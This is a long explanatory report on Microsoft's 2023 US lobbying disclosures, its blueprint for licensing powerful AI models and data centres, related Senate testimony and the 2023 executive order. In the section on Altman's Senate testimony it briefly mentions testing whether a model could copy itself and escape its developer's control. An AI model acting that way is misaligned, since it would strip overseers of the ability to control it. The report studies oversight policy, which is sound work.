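# Microsoft's 2023 federal lobbying on AI licensing and a new AI agency

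## What lobbying reports reveal, and where Microsoft stood in early 2023

In May 2023 Microsoft publicly asked the United States to create a new agency to license the most powerful AI models. Developers and data centre operators would need the government's permission before training, deploying or hosting these models. The company set out the proposal in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (the Blueprint), a paper with a foreword by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft had long employed lobbyists in Washington and did so again that year, and federal law required it to disclose how much it spent on them and what they lobbied about. OpenSecrets, a US nonprofit, compiles such disclosures into yearly totals for each client.

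Lobbying disclosures can't show that a company spent the millions it reports on getting a law it has asked for, mostly because Congress doesn't require the form to include the information needed to connect the two.

### What counts as lobbying, and who reports it

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires paid lobbyists to register and file reports, but does not limit how much they lobby. These requirements depend on the "lobbying contact", which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines as an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf about subjects listed in the Act, mainly legislation, regulations, federal programmes and nominations. Covered officials are members of Congress and their staff and, in the executive branch, the president, the vice president, the staff of the Executive Office of the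 President, senior and confidential political appointees, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a company can discuss AI standards with a government scientist without making a lobbying contact.

A "lobbyist" is someone who makes more than one such contact for a client and who, over any three-month period, spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying, including preparation. A company that employs lobbyists, as Microsoft does, files one in-house report covering all of them within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Each outside firm it hires files separately. Small operations are exempt. For companies with in-house lobbyists, the spending threshold is adjusted for inflation and has been $16,000 a quarter since January 2025. It was slightly lower in 2023, when Microsoft's spending was far above it.

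On the form, the filer picks general issue codes, such as taxation or telecommunications, and lists under each one the specific issues and bills, the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists who were active. The filer reports spending as a single good-faith estimate for the whole quarter, to the nearest $10,000. A company's estimate should include salaries, overheads, fees to outside firms, the share of trade-association dues that goes on lobbying, and the time of people who are not lobbyists. In one example from the guidance, a chief executive flies to Washington to see a defence official about a contract, and the company reports the plane ticket and a share of the salary, but not the chief executive's name.

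Filers do not state their position on an issue, so a company trying to pass a bill and one trying to kill it would write the same line. They also do not have to divide their spending between issues. Much persuasion never appears on the form, because the Act's definition of a lobbying contact excludes public speeches, articles, publications and testimony before congressional committees. Advertising that urges citizens to write to their representatives is also left out. Staff time on a policy paper counts toward the total only if the staff intended the work, when they did it, for use in lobbying contacts, and an outsider cannot tell from the form whether that was the case.

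Even the totals are less exact than they look. A company may use the tax code's definition of lobbying instead of the LDA's, but it must then include its spending on state and grass-roots lobbying, so two companies' figures may not cover the same activities. The Government Accountability Office audits a sample of reports for Congress every year and finds that most filers can back up what they file. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that filers had documents confirming the income or expenses on 94 percent of reports and all the issue codes on 87 percent. But GAO does not check whether filers reported all their lobbying, and the law does not require it to.

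### How OpenSecrets builds its totals

Adding a company's in-house lobbying reports to those filed by its outside firms risks counting some of the same money twice. Bach (2025) asked how to separate the two in *Income vs Expenses*, a thread in OpenSecrets' discussion group. Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, replied that the data hold both figures in one "amount" field, with a flag for reports filed by lobbying firms. When a client has its own lobbyists, its in-house figure should already include what it paid outside firms, so users should filter the records to avoid counting those fees twice, then add up all four quarters. *Lobbying Methodology*, an older Sunlight Foundation guide that draws on OpenSecrets' data, describes in-house reports the same way.

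West Front Strategies, one of Microsoft's outside firms, earned $60,000 from Microsoft in every quarter of 2023, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that publishes the filings. That $240,000 should already be included in Microsoft's own reported spending, so adding it to Microsoft's total would probably count it twice.

Published totals still differ. A 2024 *TIME* article, which Espiritdescali reposted on a forum, used OpenSecrets' data to put Microsoft's 2023 spending above $10 million, while Axios' *2023 tech lobbying in review* (2024) used the disclosures and put it at $9 million. If Microsoft followed the guidance, outside fees do not explain the gap. Subsidiaries might, because those with their own lobbyists generally file under their own names, and OpenSecrets' tables have a field that appears to group clients under a parent organisation.

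Auble said nobody can accurately calculate the total spent on a single issue, since most reports list several issues and don't show how the money is divided among them. For AI, OpenSecrets instead counts the organisations whose forms contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". By that measure, the number lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, according to the article that Espiritdescali reposted. A company with one AI line among dozens counts the same as a start-up that lobbies on nothing else, and the search would presumably miss a form that named only an AI bill without those words in its title. Two congressional staffers told *TIME* that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that AI came up more often.

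### Microsoft's report for January to March 2023

Microsoft signed its first in-house lobbying report of 2023 on 20 April, the filing deadline, five weeks before it published the Blueprint. The filing (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2023) lists 13 issue codes and about 90 lines of specific issues. The issues include transfer pricing, patent reform, visas for skilled workers, mid-band spectrum, children's safety online, carbon removal, the defence budget and funding for high-speed rail in the Pacific Northwest.

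Microsoft gave AI one line of its own: "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI), including Facial Recognition". It is seventeenth of 29 under the code for the computer industry, just before data breach legislation. Microsoft listed the Algorithmic Accountability Act eight lines later. That bill would have made companies assess the effects of automated systems they use for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, but it would not have set up licences for AI models. Microsoft marked it "no bill number" because its sponsors had not yet reintroduced it in the Congress that opened in January. The entry does not show whether Microsoft supported or opposed the bill.

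A reader also can't tell whom Microsoft lobbied on AI. Microsoft gave one list for the whole computer-industry code, naming both houses of Congress, 25 departments and agencies (including the Postal Service) and 14 lobbyists. The lobbyists may have raised AI with the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), or only with a few Senate offices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that January, appears only under the science code, where Microsoft listed nothing on AI; its parent, the Commerce Department, appears under both. Eight of the lobbyists appear under all 13 codes, which suggests that Microsoft lists its core team by default. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, entries must be enough on their own to inform the public of the specific issues, a standard that "issues related to" AI barely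 meets.

Microsoft had already listed "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI)" in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2020), which it signed that July. This was more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the line was not a response to the chatbot. West Front's reports are slightly more informative. In ProPublica's copies, the firm listed AI for Microsoft in late 2018 and through 2019, dropped it from 2020 to 2022, and listed it again in the first quarter of 2023, the first full quarter after ChatGPT came out. The relisting weakly suggests renewed attention to AI, but it gives no evidence about licences.

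### The line that begins with "Licensing"

The first entry under the computer-industry code is "Licensing, competition, trade, and government procurement". It does not mention AI and is much older than Microsoft's May proposal, but a reader who knows of the proposal and searches the filings for "licensing" would find this entry and could easily mistake it for early lobbying on AI licences.

The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2009), which Microsoft signed that January, contains the entry "Licensing, competition, and government procurement in the software industry". By 2020 the company had added "trade" but kept the ending "in the software industry". According to extracts in *Microsoft Has Spent Over $10 Million Lobbying The Federal Government*, by the advocacy group Accountable.US, Microsoft still used that ending in the first quarter of 2022 and dropped it in the second, some months before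 ChatGPT and about a year before the Blueprint. The shortened entry also appears in Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2025, as reproduced by the data vendor Quiver Quantitative.

The entry most likely concerns software licensing, the sale of rights to use a program, which is a large part of Microsoft's business and is unrelated to government permission to train a model. Software licensing was being debated in Washington in early 2023. The last entry under the same code is the Strengthening Agency Management and Oversight of Software Assets Act. NetChoice (2023), a trade group that wanted the bill passed, described the autumn 2022 version as requiring each federal agency to account rigorously for its commercial software and its licences. Microsoft sells software to those agencies, so it had an interest in the outcome.

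The report contains other old wording too. Microsoft listed two antitrust bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Open App Markets Act, under their numbers from the previous Congress, which had lapsed in January. It seems to have copied parts of the list from one quarter to the next without much editing, so a phrase that appeared in earlier reports is not good evidence of a new campaign.

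### What Microsoft had at stake

Microsoft still had reasons to care about AI rules in early 2023. That January it announced a new multiyear investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Press reports put the amount at $10 billion. Under the partnership, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, Azure, was the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's research and products. The licensing plan that Microsoft published in May would apply both to leading developers of the most powerful models, such as OpenAI, and to the data centres that host them, such as Microsoft's own. The two companies' Washington operations were also close. Chan Park, one of the eight lobbyists whom Microsoft listed under every code in its first-quarter report, moved to OpenAI and became its top lobbyist, according to Axios.

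Microsoft also had an acquisition to defend in Washington. In January 2022 it had agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, a video game publisher, for $68.7 billion. The FTC moved to block the purchase that December, arguing that it would let Microsoft suppress competitors to its Xbox consoles and its subscription and cloud-gaming business. A federal judge denied the commission's request for an injunction in July 2023, so the dispute was active throughout the first quarter of that year. Microsoft's report for that quarter lists "Competition Policy and antitrust enforcement" under a code where the company named only the House and Senate as contacts. The company named the FTC under the computer and consumer codes.

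Accountable.US treated Microsoft's lobbying in this period as a merger campaign. Its figure of over $10 million spent "on merger issues" is the sum of Microsoft's total lobbying spending in each quarter from the start of 2022, including its lobbying on spectrum, visas and carbon removal. Among the entries it picked out as relevant to the merger is the one that begins with "Licensing", which would be equally weak evidence of a campaign for AI licences. Microsoft's filings don't show how much it spent on either issue, and neither do those of the outside firms it hired. For example, ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship* page for one of these firms, the Gibson Group, lists "the proposed Activision merger" and artificial intelligence next to each other, with no amount for either.

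## The May 2023 proposal for AI licences and a new agency

Microsoft published its blueprint, *Governing AI*, on 25 May 2023, and Brad Smith presented it the same morning in a speech in Washington. Nine days earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive of Microsoft's partner OpenAI, had asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license powerful AI models. In the paper, Microsoft endorsed his call and said it would support a new regulator to run the scheme. Given the paper's length, Microsoft had probably begun it before Altman testified. The company described the plan as partly a response to the White House's recent request for safety commitments from AI companies.

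### What Altman asked for

At the hearing on 16 May, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts to check that models met the standards.

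Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define the models it covered. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, the process in which a model learns from data. He would have preferred a list of capabilities, such as being able to change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she couldn't picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, he replied that he did not want one for what models could do at the time. He was thinking of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people.

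Pillsbury, a law firm, listed Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported a federal AI agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, told Graham that she didn't think the country needed one, although some AI tools might need a licence. Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

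### Different rules for three layers

The Blueprint has five points: build on government safety frameworks such as NIST's, require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, fit regulation to how the technology is built, make AI more open to the public and academics, and form public-private partnerships to deal with the social problems AI brings. Licensing falls mostly under the third point, which Smith called the most substantive part of the paper.

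Microsoft divided the technology into three layers. The top layer is applications, the products people use, such as ChatGPT. The middle layer is models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, each of which can support many applications. The bottom layer is the data centres where developers train and run the models.

Microsoft mostly wanted the government to enforce existing laws on AI applications. A bank may not use AI to discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, for example, because such discrimination is already illegal. Existing regulators would need more AI specialists. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would have to judge how companies used AI in clinical trials. A company would not need a licence merely to offer an application.

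Microsoft argued that the most powerful models and their data centres would need new law because these models are hard to predict. As developers made them larger, abilities appeared that Microsoft and others had not foreseen and could not have observed in smaller versions. The company had sometimes learned the limits of a model only after letting users try it. It also argued that some developers would be careless or malicious, and that society should not have to depend on the good judgment of the rest.

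### Which models would need a licence

Microsoft wanted licences only for "highly capable AI models", which it described as a small number of very advanced models, some of them redefining the frontier. It suggested starting with a threshold based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, but did not propose a figure. Compute is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and Microsoft expected it to become a worse guide as better algorithms achieved more with less compute. It therefore wanted governments to move "in short order" to a threshold based on capabilities that matter for safety and security. Altman had offered Ossoff the same two options for a threshold.

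Microsoft did not discuss how differently the two thresholds would work. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a compute threshold applies, but it can't be sure of a model's capabilities until after training and testing, and according to Microsoft not always then. A threshold based only on capabilities would therefore be hard to combine with advance notice of training, and regulators would probably have to keep a compute limit for that purpose.

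Microsoft and Altman may also have had different models in mind. Altman told Hirono that licensing was for future systems. Microsoft wrote of "today's highly capable AI models" and used GPT-4 as an example of the new class, which suggests that it expected the rules to cover models already in use.

### What a licensed developer would have to do

The proposed licence was meant to make development and deployment safe, keep information flowing between developers and the regulator, and give countries with similar aims a basis for cooperation. Microsoft thought cooperation was necessary because anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can easily move them to another country.

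Developers would notify the regulator before large training runs. They would assess each model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities. Their own staff and outside experts would test it extensively before release, with several checkpoints along the way. Developers would then control deployment according to the risks that remained and how well users, regulators and others could manage them. Monitoring would continue after release.

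The Blueprint covers all of these conditions in one paragraph. Microsoft did not say what result would count as passing a test, who would choose the outside experts, or whether the regulator could stop a project at a checkpoint. Those details would determine whether the licence would block unsafe models or be mostly paperwork.

### Licences for data centres

Microsoft wanted to license data centres mainly to make the model licences enforceable. Developers of the most powerful models need specialised chips and huge amounts of computing power, so a regulator that supervises the data centres with that equipment can find the developers too. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly comply with export controls. Once licensed, it would have to protect models from attack and exchange information about threats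 with the developer and the regulator.

Microsoft borrowed some of the other duties from banking, where "know your customer" rules make banks verify who their clients are and look for suspicious transactions. It extended the idea to "cloud, customer and content":

- **Cloud:** the developer of a powerful model must know where it is training and running the model. In practice it would have to use licensed data centres, as Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, told senators that September.
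- **Customer:** for sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with the customer must know who is using the model. That could be the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator. Microsoft left open which of them should collect and keep the data.
- **Content:** people should be able to tell from a label or other mark when AI has made a video or audio file, at least in important situations. This duty does not depend on a model licence.

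A separate rule would cover AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic, regardless of how much compute went into training it. The government would decide which systems were risky enough to need safety brakes, developers would build in a way to disengage or switch off the AI, and operators would test the brakes. Such systems could run only in licensed facilities, so that the facility's operator could step in if the system's own brake failed.

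### From a training run to a release

Under the proposal, a start-up planning to train a model with more compute than anyone had used before would exceed the compute threshold, so the rules would apply before the model existed. The first permission needed would be a licence for the data centre. The start-up could use a data centre that already had one, or build its own and apply. It would then have to report the planned training run to the regulator.

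It is unclear whether a developer also needs permission to start training. Microsoft wrote of a licence "to develop or deploy" a model, which suggests that it does. But a chart in the same chapter shows the government setting safety and security requirements that a model must meet before release and then licensing its deployment, which suggests that notice is enough to start training. The wording on data centres also varies, with one passage covering those used for testing or deployment and the chart also including those used for training.

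Microsoft suggested, as one possible approach, that data centre operators report to the regulator any use of compute that looks like a large training run. This would help the regulator catch a developer that had not given notice. During training, the start-up also assesses the model's risks and goes through the checkpoints, where it may have to report again.

Once the model is ready, the start-up's staff and outside experts test it, and the start-up tells the agency about the tests. It then needs a licence to deploy the model, whichever reading of the earlier stage is right. The licence allows only certain uses and requires the start-up to run the model in a licensed data centre. After release, the start-up monitors the model and reports problems to the government, and either it or another company in the chain checks the identity of customers for sensitive uses. If a power company later wants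 to use the model to help run the grid, the safety-brake rules also apply.

### What the plan meant for competitors

As written, the plan would not regulate most developers. Microsoft said it aimed to regulate only the few models at the frontier, not the "rich ecosystem" of existing models. Developers could choose between several licensed data centre companies or qualify to run their own facilities. Infrastructure companies could do the same, and Microsoft wrote that they would not have to use a very large cloud provider "such as Microsoft".

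Microsoft's example of a data centre for training frontier models was the Iowa complex where OpenAI trained GPT-4. It had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 advanced graphics chips. Few start-ups could afford to build anything similar, even if they were allowed to, so most developers of frontier models would have to rent from a licensed operator, and Microsoft would presumably be one of the main ones. Running a finished model takes less specialised equipment than training it, but Microsoft said that running one also required very substantial investment.

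The plan has a harder problem with open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Fortune* that these developers could hardly meet a duty to know their customers. They also could not keep a published model in licensed data centres. Microsoft called smaller open-source models important, and the threshold would probably exempt them. But the company did not explain how the developer of an open model above the threshold could get a licence, so the plan might effectively ban the most powerful open models.

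### An agency without a design

Microsoft asked for a new agency but barely described it. Smith wrote in his foreword that new rules for these models would be "best implemented by a new government agency", and the company supported "a new regulator" in the licensing chapter. It did not say where in government the agency would sit, who would lead it, or how Congress would fund and staff it. CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI* reported that Smith wanted an independent agency, but he did not call it "independent" in the speech.

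The proposal is just as vague about the agency's powers. Altman had wanted the agency to be able to take licences away. Microsoft promised to help governments enforce the scheme but did not mention fines, appeals or revoking licences. It also did not explain how the agency would share work with existing bodies, such as the Department of Homeland Security, which already identifies critical infrastructure. The company acknowledged that all its ideas needed more development. To turn them into a bill, Congress would first have had to make most of the decisions about the agency.

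Other technology companies disputed the need for a new agency. IBM argued that existing agencies should regulate AI because they understood their own sectors, as CNN (2023) reported on the day of the launch. Google, in a policy paper published shortly before, also wanted existing regulators to update their rules, though Kahn noted that its plan could lead to a new body later. Microsoft agreed with both companies about applications, and quoted Google's recommendation with approval, but disagreed about the models themselves. The best argument for Microsoft's position is that a single model may serve banks, hospitals and airlines at once, so no sector's regulator is clearly responsible for it. But a new agency takes time to set up, and Montgomery had warned senators against delaying action on existing risks.

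### Smith's speech in Washington

Smith spoke for about an hour to an audience that included members of Congress, government officials, labour leaders and civil society groups. CNN described the event as equal parts product pitch and policy proposal, and Smith spent part of it showing how Microsoft's software could turn a memo into slides. He was more direct about licensing than the paper was. In *Governing AI*, the podcast version of the speech, he said, "We would benefit from a new agency here in the United States." He compared powerful models to aeroplanes, cars and new foods, and concluded that "AI will require a license".

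He also wanted licensing to move quickly so that it would not slow innovation. But extensive outside testing takes time, and neither the speech nor the paper set a deadline for the agency's decisions. Smith acknowledged that Microsoft had a place in every layer of the system he described, but said it would be "a huge mistake" to think the plan was only about big companies. "Any company can build and operate its own data center," he said.

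Representative Ritchie Torres of New York asked how Congress could regulate AI while staying ahead of China. Smith answered that the United States, the European Union, Britain and other countries should agree on a common model of regulation, according to Treasury & Risk (2023), which carried Bloomberg's report. He shared the concern that other parts of the world might not adopt the same safeguards, but he did not explain how licensing would affect American companies if China did not require licences. Bloomberg described the idea of an agency as still far from becoming legislation.

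GeekWire, citing an interview with *The Washington Post*, reported that Smith had also shared the proposals with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who was working on his own AI framework. Unlike the speech and the paper, that private exchange was probably a lobbying contact, though Microsoft would have had to name Smith on its form only if he counted as a lobbyist.

### The request for an executive order

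Microsoft also asked President Biden for an executive order, which would not need action by Congress. The order would require companies that sell critical AI systems to the federal government to attest that they follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework was voluntary, but the order would let the government use its purchasing power to make companies adopt it.

Microsoft worked out this plan in more detail than its proposal for a new agency. The White House's Office of Management and Budget would tell federal agencies to buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from vendors that had made the attestation. Critical decision systems are those that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important resources or services. A new NIST office for the framework could set the minimum standard, give guidance and help train the officials who buy AI. The General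 Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, would help write standard contract language for agencies to use if they wished.

This would be a much weaker check than a licence, because vendors would vouch for themselves and companies that did not sell to the government would have no new duty. But the order would cover systems that the licensing plan would miss. For example, a simple program that helps decide who gets a public benefit could count as a critical decision system even though its model is far less capable than frontier models.

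Microsoft would have had little trouble complying, since it promised at the same time to apply the framework to all its AI services. Microsoft (2023) repeated the proposed steps almost word for word in a list of voluntary commitments dated 19 July, and restated its support for licensing highly capable models. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October.

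## What Microsoft reported lobbying on during the rest of 2023

Microsoft spent $9 million on federal lobbying in 2023, the year it called for AI licensing, down from $9.8 million in 2022, according to Axios. But it reported lobbying on more AI bills than any of its large competitors. None of the bills that can be traced would have required a licence for an AI model or set up an agency to grant one.

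### Spending by quarter

Microsoft spent $2.3 million in the third quarter, according to Axios, and $2.1 million in the fourth. That leaves about $4.6 million for the first half of the year, or $2.3 million a quarter. Spending could still have risen around the Blueprint's launch in May if it was unusually low in the first quarter. In the fourth quarter, when President Biden signed his executive order on AI, Microsoft spent slightly less than its average for the rest of the year.

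| Company | 2022 | 2023 | Jan–Jun 2023 | Jul–Sep 2023 | Oct–Dec 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $9.8m | $9.0m | $4.6m | $2.3m | $2.1m |
| Google | $11.0m | $12.0m | $6.2m | $3.0m | $2.8m |
| Amazon | $19.7m | $17.8m | $9.0m | $4.3m | $4.5m |
| Meta | $19.0m | $19.3m | $9.5m | $5.1m | $4.7m |

The figures come from Axios, except those for January to June, which are each year's total minus the last two quarters and are rough because Axios rounded its numbers. Microsoft spent less than Google, Meta and Amazon, and also less than Apple, which spent $9.6 million. Google and Meta increased their spending in 2023 while Microsoft and Amazon cut theirs, so the big AI developers did not all respond to ChatGPT by spending more on federal lobbying.

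*TIME*, using OpenSecrets' data, had put Microsoft's 2023 spending above $10 million. The difference probably comes from how OpenSecrets compiles its totals, because its figures are higher for the other companies too. OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* puts the five biggest technology companies' spending at $55.5 million for the first nine months of 2023. Axios' figures for Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta total about $50.6 million for the same months, which makes OpenSecrets' total about 10 percent higher. Raising Microsoft's $9 million by the same proportion gives $9.9 million, close to *TIME*'s figure. Subsidiaries' separate filings may account for the difference, but neither outlet explains it.

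Free Press, a media advocacy group, puts Microsoft's lobbying spending for 2024 at $10,353,764, crediting the Center for Responsive Politics, the organisation behind OpenSecrets. Spending fell by about 8 percent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' figures, and rose by less than 4 percent from 2023 to 2024, according to OpenSecrets'. Combining Axios' figure for 2022 with *TIME*'s for 2023 and Free Press's for 2024 would show a steady rise, but most of it would come from switching sources after 2022.

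Even with a flat total, Microsoft could have shifted its lobbying towards AI by moving lobbyists from the Activision merger. There is more evidence of growth in later years. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google in the lead.

### The 12 AI bills

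Microsoft lobbied on at least 12 AI bills between January and September 2023, by OpenSecrets' count. Google reported lobbying on four, and Meta and Amazon on three each. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, counted at least 48 AI bills introduced that year. Neither chamber of Congress had voted on any of them by the time OpenSecrets published its count.

The count partly reflects how companies fill in the form. Microsoft lists its issues at length. Apple named no AI bills and wrote only "Issues related to artificial intelligence and safety", so it scored zero, although its lobbyists may have discussed the same bills. The count also gives a bill that Microsoft's lobbyists mentioned once the same weight as one they worked on all year.

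OpenSecrets names three of Microsoft's bills:

- **The AI Labeling Act** would require a clear and lasting notice on media made with AI. Google and Meta lobbied on it too.
- **The National AI Commission Act** would create a commission of 20 people to advise the federal government on AI. Google also lobbied on this one.
- **The Algorithmic Accountability Act**, which Microsoft had already listed in its first-quarter report, would put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of making companies assess their automated decisions.

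OpenSecrets found that none of the three companies had taken a public position on the labelling bill. It is reasonable to guess that Microsoft liked the bill's aim, because the bill resembles the Blueprint's "content" duty. Microsoft also helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a way to attach information about a file's origin to the file. The American Federation of Teachers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also lobbied on the bill, possibly for different outcomes.

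The commission would be the closest of the three to the agency Microsoft wanted, but it could only give advice, not stop a training run or refuse a licence. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would create binding duties, but an existing regulator would enforce them, and they would apply to decisions about people, whatever the size of the model.

The other nine or more bills are harder to identify. Microsoft's report for the third quarter of 2024, published by the U.S. Senate, lists two AI bills that were before Congress by September 2023 and may have been among the 12. Neither would create a licence or a regulator. The CREATE AI Act would set up a national research infrastructure with public tools and datasets. The REAL Political Ads Act would require political advertisements to disclose images or video made with generative AI, according to the Congressional Record Index's *Advertising* (2023).

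The same 2024 report includes two Senate bills that cannot have been in the count, because their sponsors introduced them in November 2023. One would require federal agencies to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Microsoft wanted the government to use in its purchasing. The other would have the companies behind the highest-risk systems certify their own compliance with federal standards, a much weaker check than a licence.

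At least one bill before Congress in 2023 involved licences, though not for AI models. George Washington University's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023) describes a bill under which executives of dominant online platforms would have to certify each year that they were complying with its rules or risk losing their licence. Whether Microsoft lobbied on that bill is unconfirmed.

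### Smith's testimony on the Senate framework

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law that was closer to Microsoft's licensing proposal. They proposed that an independent oversight body license AI. On 12 September, Brad Smith testified before the Senate subcommittee that the two senators led.

Smith called their framework "a strong and positive step" and said Microsoft supported its licensing approach. He thought it sensibly balanced protecting the public with allowing innovation, but acknowledged that Congress would have to settle many "hugely important details", which he left open. Like the Blueprint, his written testimony endorsed the idea of a regulator much more firmly than any particular design for one.

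In some respects Smith went further than Microsoft had in May. The Blueprint had asked for a new regulator without saying how independent it should be, and Smith now endorsed an independent one. He also described the framework as covering "AI models and uses". The Blueprint would not have required a licence merely to offer an application, so licensing uses could bring in many more businesses. Smith may not have meant to endorse that, since elsewhere in the testimony he asked Congress to consider where existing laws would be enough if the government enforced them well.

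Smith also agreed with the senators that Congress should replace Section 230 for AI. The law shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and Smith said AI needed a more suitable approach. A new rule could have exposed Microsoft to more lawsuits over its own chatbot.

Smith was more specific about safety brakes for critical infrastructure. He suggested that regulators start with highly capable systems that affected large networks, handled physical inputs and outputs, ran at least partly on their own, and could cause large-scale harm if they failed. He said few systems met that description in 2023, but he did not want Congress to wait until more did.

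He again asked that government suppliers attest to following NIST's framework, this time addressing Congress instead of the president. He said Congress could begin with critical decision systems and extend the rule to other purchases later.

Smith's testimony is much better evidence of what Microsoft wanted than the 12-bill count, because he stated a position. Microsoft had to report as lobbying any private meetings its lobbyists had with Senate staff about the framework, but not the testimony.

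At least one other organisation named the framework in its lobbying report, even though the framework had no bill number. That filing, published by ProPublica, lists the "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" as proposed legislation, alongside the AI Labeling Act and work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Microsoft did not name the framework in its report for the third quarter of 2024. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft named it in its reports for the second half of 2023, when the proposal was new.

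### The Blueprint and the 2023 executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department. The order did not create a licence or a new regulator.

| What the Blueprint asked for | What the order did | Outcome |
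|---|---|---|
| Licences to develop or deploy highly capable models | Developers report training plans, security measures and who holds the model weights | Reduced to reporting |
| Extensive testing before release, partly by outside experts | Developers report the results of safety tests, with no pass mark | Reduced to reporting |
| Licences for the data centres behind these models | Owners of very large computing clusters report their location and power | Reduced to reporting |
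| Checks on customers for sensitive uses | Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Partly adopted |
| Labels on AI-made audio and video | Commerce develops guidance on watermarks and authentication | Guidance only |
| Safety brakes on AI in critical infrastructure | Agencies assess the risks and write safety guidelines | No brake requirement |
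| Suppliers attest to following NIST's framework | The White House budget office sets rules for agencies' own use of AI | No attestation |
| More access to AI for academics | The National Science Foundation starts a pilot of a shared research resource | Adopted as a pilot |
| A new agency | Existing departments do the work, with a White House council to coordinate them | Absent |

The order's method for choosing which models to cover was close to Microsoft's plan to start with compute and move to capabilities. The order defined the models by their capabilities, but until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. GPT-4 was probably below the main threshold, although Microsoft had used it as an example of a model that should need a licence. In practice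 the duty was aimed at future models, as Sam Altman had wanted.

Requiring reports is a much weaker power than licensing. A developer whose model did badly in a safety test had to tell the government, but the order did not require the developer to fix the model or delay its release. Officials would at least learn which companies were training the largest models, information a licensing agency would also need.

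A president can reorganise existing work and set up councils, but a regulator with the power to license private companies would need a law from Congress, so the absence of an agency does not mean that the White House rejected Microsoft's idea. A fairer test of Microsoft's success is its one specific request for an executive order. It had asked Biden to make suppliers of critical AI systems attest that they followed NIST's framework, and the order did not include that. The order told the budget office to recommend, among other things, that agencies get independent evaluations of suppliers' claims, which is stricter than letting suppliers vouch for themselves.

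Microsoft was only one of several possible sources of the overlap between the two documents, so similar wording can't show who influenced whom. OpenSecrets cites a *Politico* report that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had a significant role in drafting the order's reporting and security requirements, the parts that most resemble a reduced version of Microsoft's plan. Altman had also asked for licensing and a compute threshold. The White House may also have influenced Microsoft, which described the Blueprint as partly a response to the White House's request for safety commitments.

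### Did Microsoft report lobbying on the order?

No lobbying report is confirmed to show that Microsoft lobbied on the 2023 executive order or on its partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft named neither in its reports for the first quarter of 2023, before the order existed, and the third quarter of 2024. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft named either in its reports for April to December 2023.

Microsoft probably had at least a general AI entry in all three of those reports. Its line on AI and facial recognition and its old "Licensing" line both appear word for word in the U.S. Senate's copy of the early 2023 report and in the late 2024 report. A lobbyist who discussed the order with White House staff might have considered the general AI line enough to cover that discussion.

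Companies can name executive orders on the form. Oracle listed two by number, both about cybersecurity, in its report for the third quarter of 2023, also published by the U.S. Senate. The AI order had no number until the end of October, so Microsoft could first have listed the signed order in its fourth-quarter report. Any earlier lobbying would have been about an order that did not yet exist, which is easier to describe vaguely.

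Microsoft paid the outside firm FifeStrategies $50,000 in each quarter of 2023, according to the firm's reports, which ProPublica reproduces. The firm lobbied only the House and Senate, mostly on defence spending, including money for a headset that Microsoft was developing for the Army. It listed "artificial intelligence" in all four quarters but never named the executive order, OpenAI or AI licences. It had first listed AI for Microsoft in the second quarter of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so it did not add the entry in response to ChatGPT or the Blueprint.

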